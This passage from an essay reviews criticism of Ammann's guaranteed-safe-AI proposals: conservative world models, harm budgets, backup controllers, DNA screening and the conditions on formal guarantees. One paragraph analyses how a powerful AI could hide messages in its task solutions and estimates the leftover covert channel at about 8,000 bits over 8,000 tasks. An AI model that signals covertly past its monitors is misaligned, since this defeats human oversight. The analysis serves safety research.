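One objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Ammann answers that a model need not be exact if it errs on the safe side. For example, a model can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. For a cumulative budget, erring on the safe side means overestimating harm rather than underestimating it. But if the monitor overestimates harm tenfold, the agent has to stop after using a tenth of what it could safely have used.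 In the discussion below Ammann's post, one critic called it "risible" to claim that cautious models could be both sound and useful. Another asked how anyone could build one for human psychology.

Ammann thinks natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety, so she doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots. She considers it better suited to well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

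Critics also doubt that proofs can cover long periods. Ammann suggests letting an advanced controller run only while a simpler backup could still return the system to safety, so that the verifier has to check only a few steps ahead. This makes sense for a vehicle that can always brake, but it doesn't limit harm that the backup can't reverse, such as money already paid out, unless the specification also includes a running total of that harm.

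The same weakness affects her proposal for stopping a powerful AI from hiding messages in its solutions. She would require a proof that each solution is the only correct one, so the AI could only answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit per task. Over 8,000 tasks, it could still convey up to 8,000 bits, enough for about 1,000 characters of text.

The two sides disagree widely about how to specify which DNA is dangerous. According to one critique, predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann would instead check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests letting machines make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. His rule is much easier to verify, but the board would still have to consider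 what customers could assemble from several approved sequences.

Some critics object to the word "guarantee", arguing that a real guarantee would make monitoring after deployment pointless. Ammann answers that the proof depends on a model of the world, so a monitor must check whether the model still fits. This is a good reason to monitor, but it also means that developers should state the guarantee's conditions. They can promise that total harm will stay below *B* if the monitor records every relevant action and never underestimates an action's harm.

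One critic dismissed the programme as "vaporware". A supporter replied that the original paper was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British research funding agency, was paying for projects to test the idea. Ammann also expected AI to do much of the modelling and proof-writing. AI systems have since become far better at writing machine-checked proofs, so the cost of labour is a weaker objection than it was in early 2025. But they could prove that software implements the faulty deposit formula as easily as the corrected one, so someone still has to check the specification itself. The verified agents that Dantas and colleagues reviewed also handled far fewer actions than the thousands or millions over which small harms can add up.
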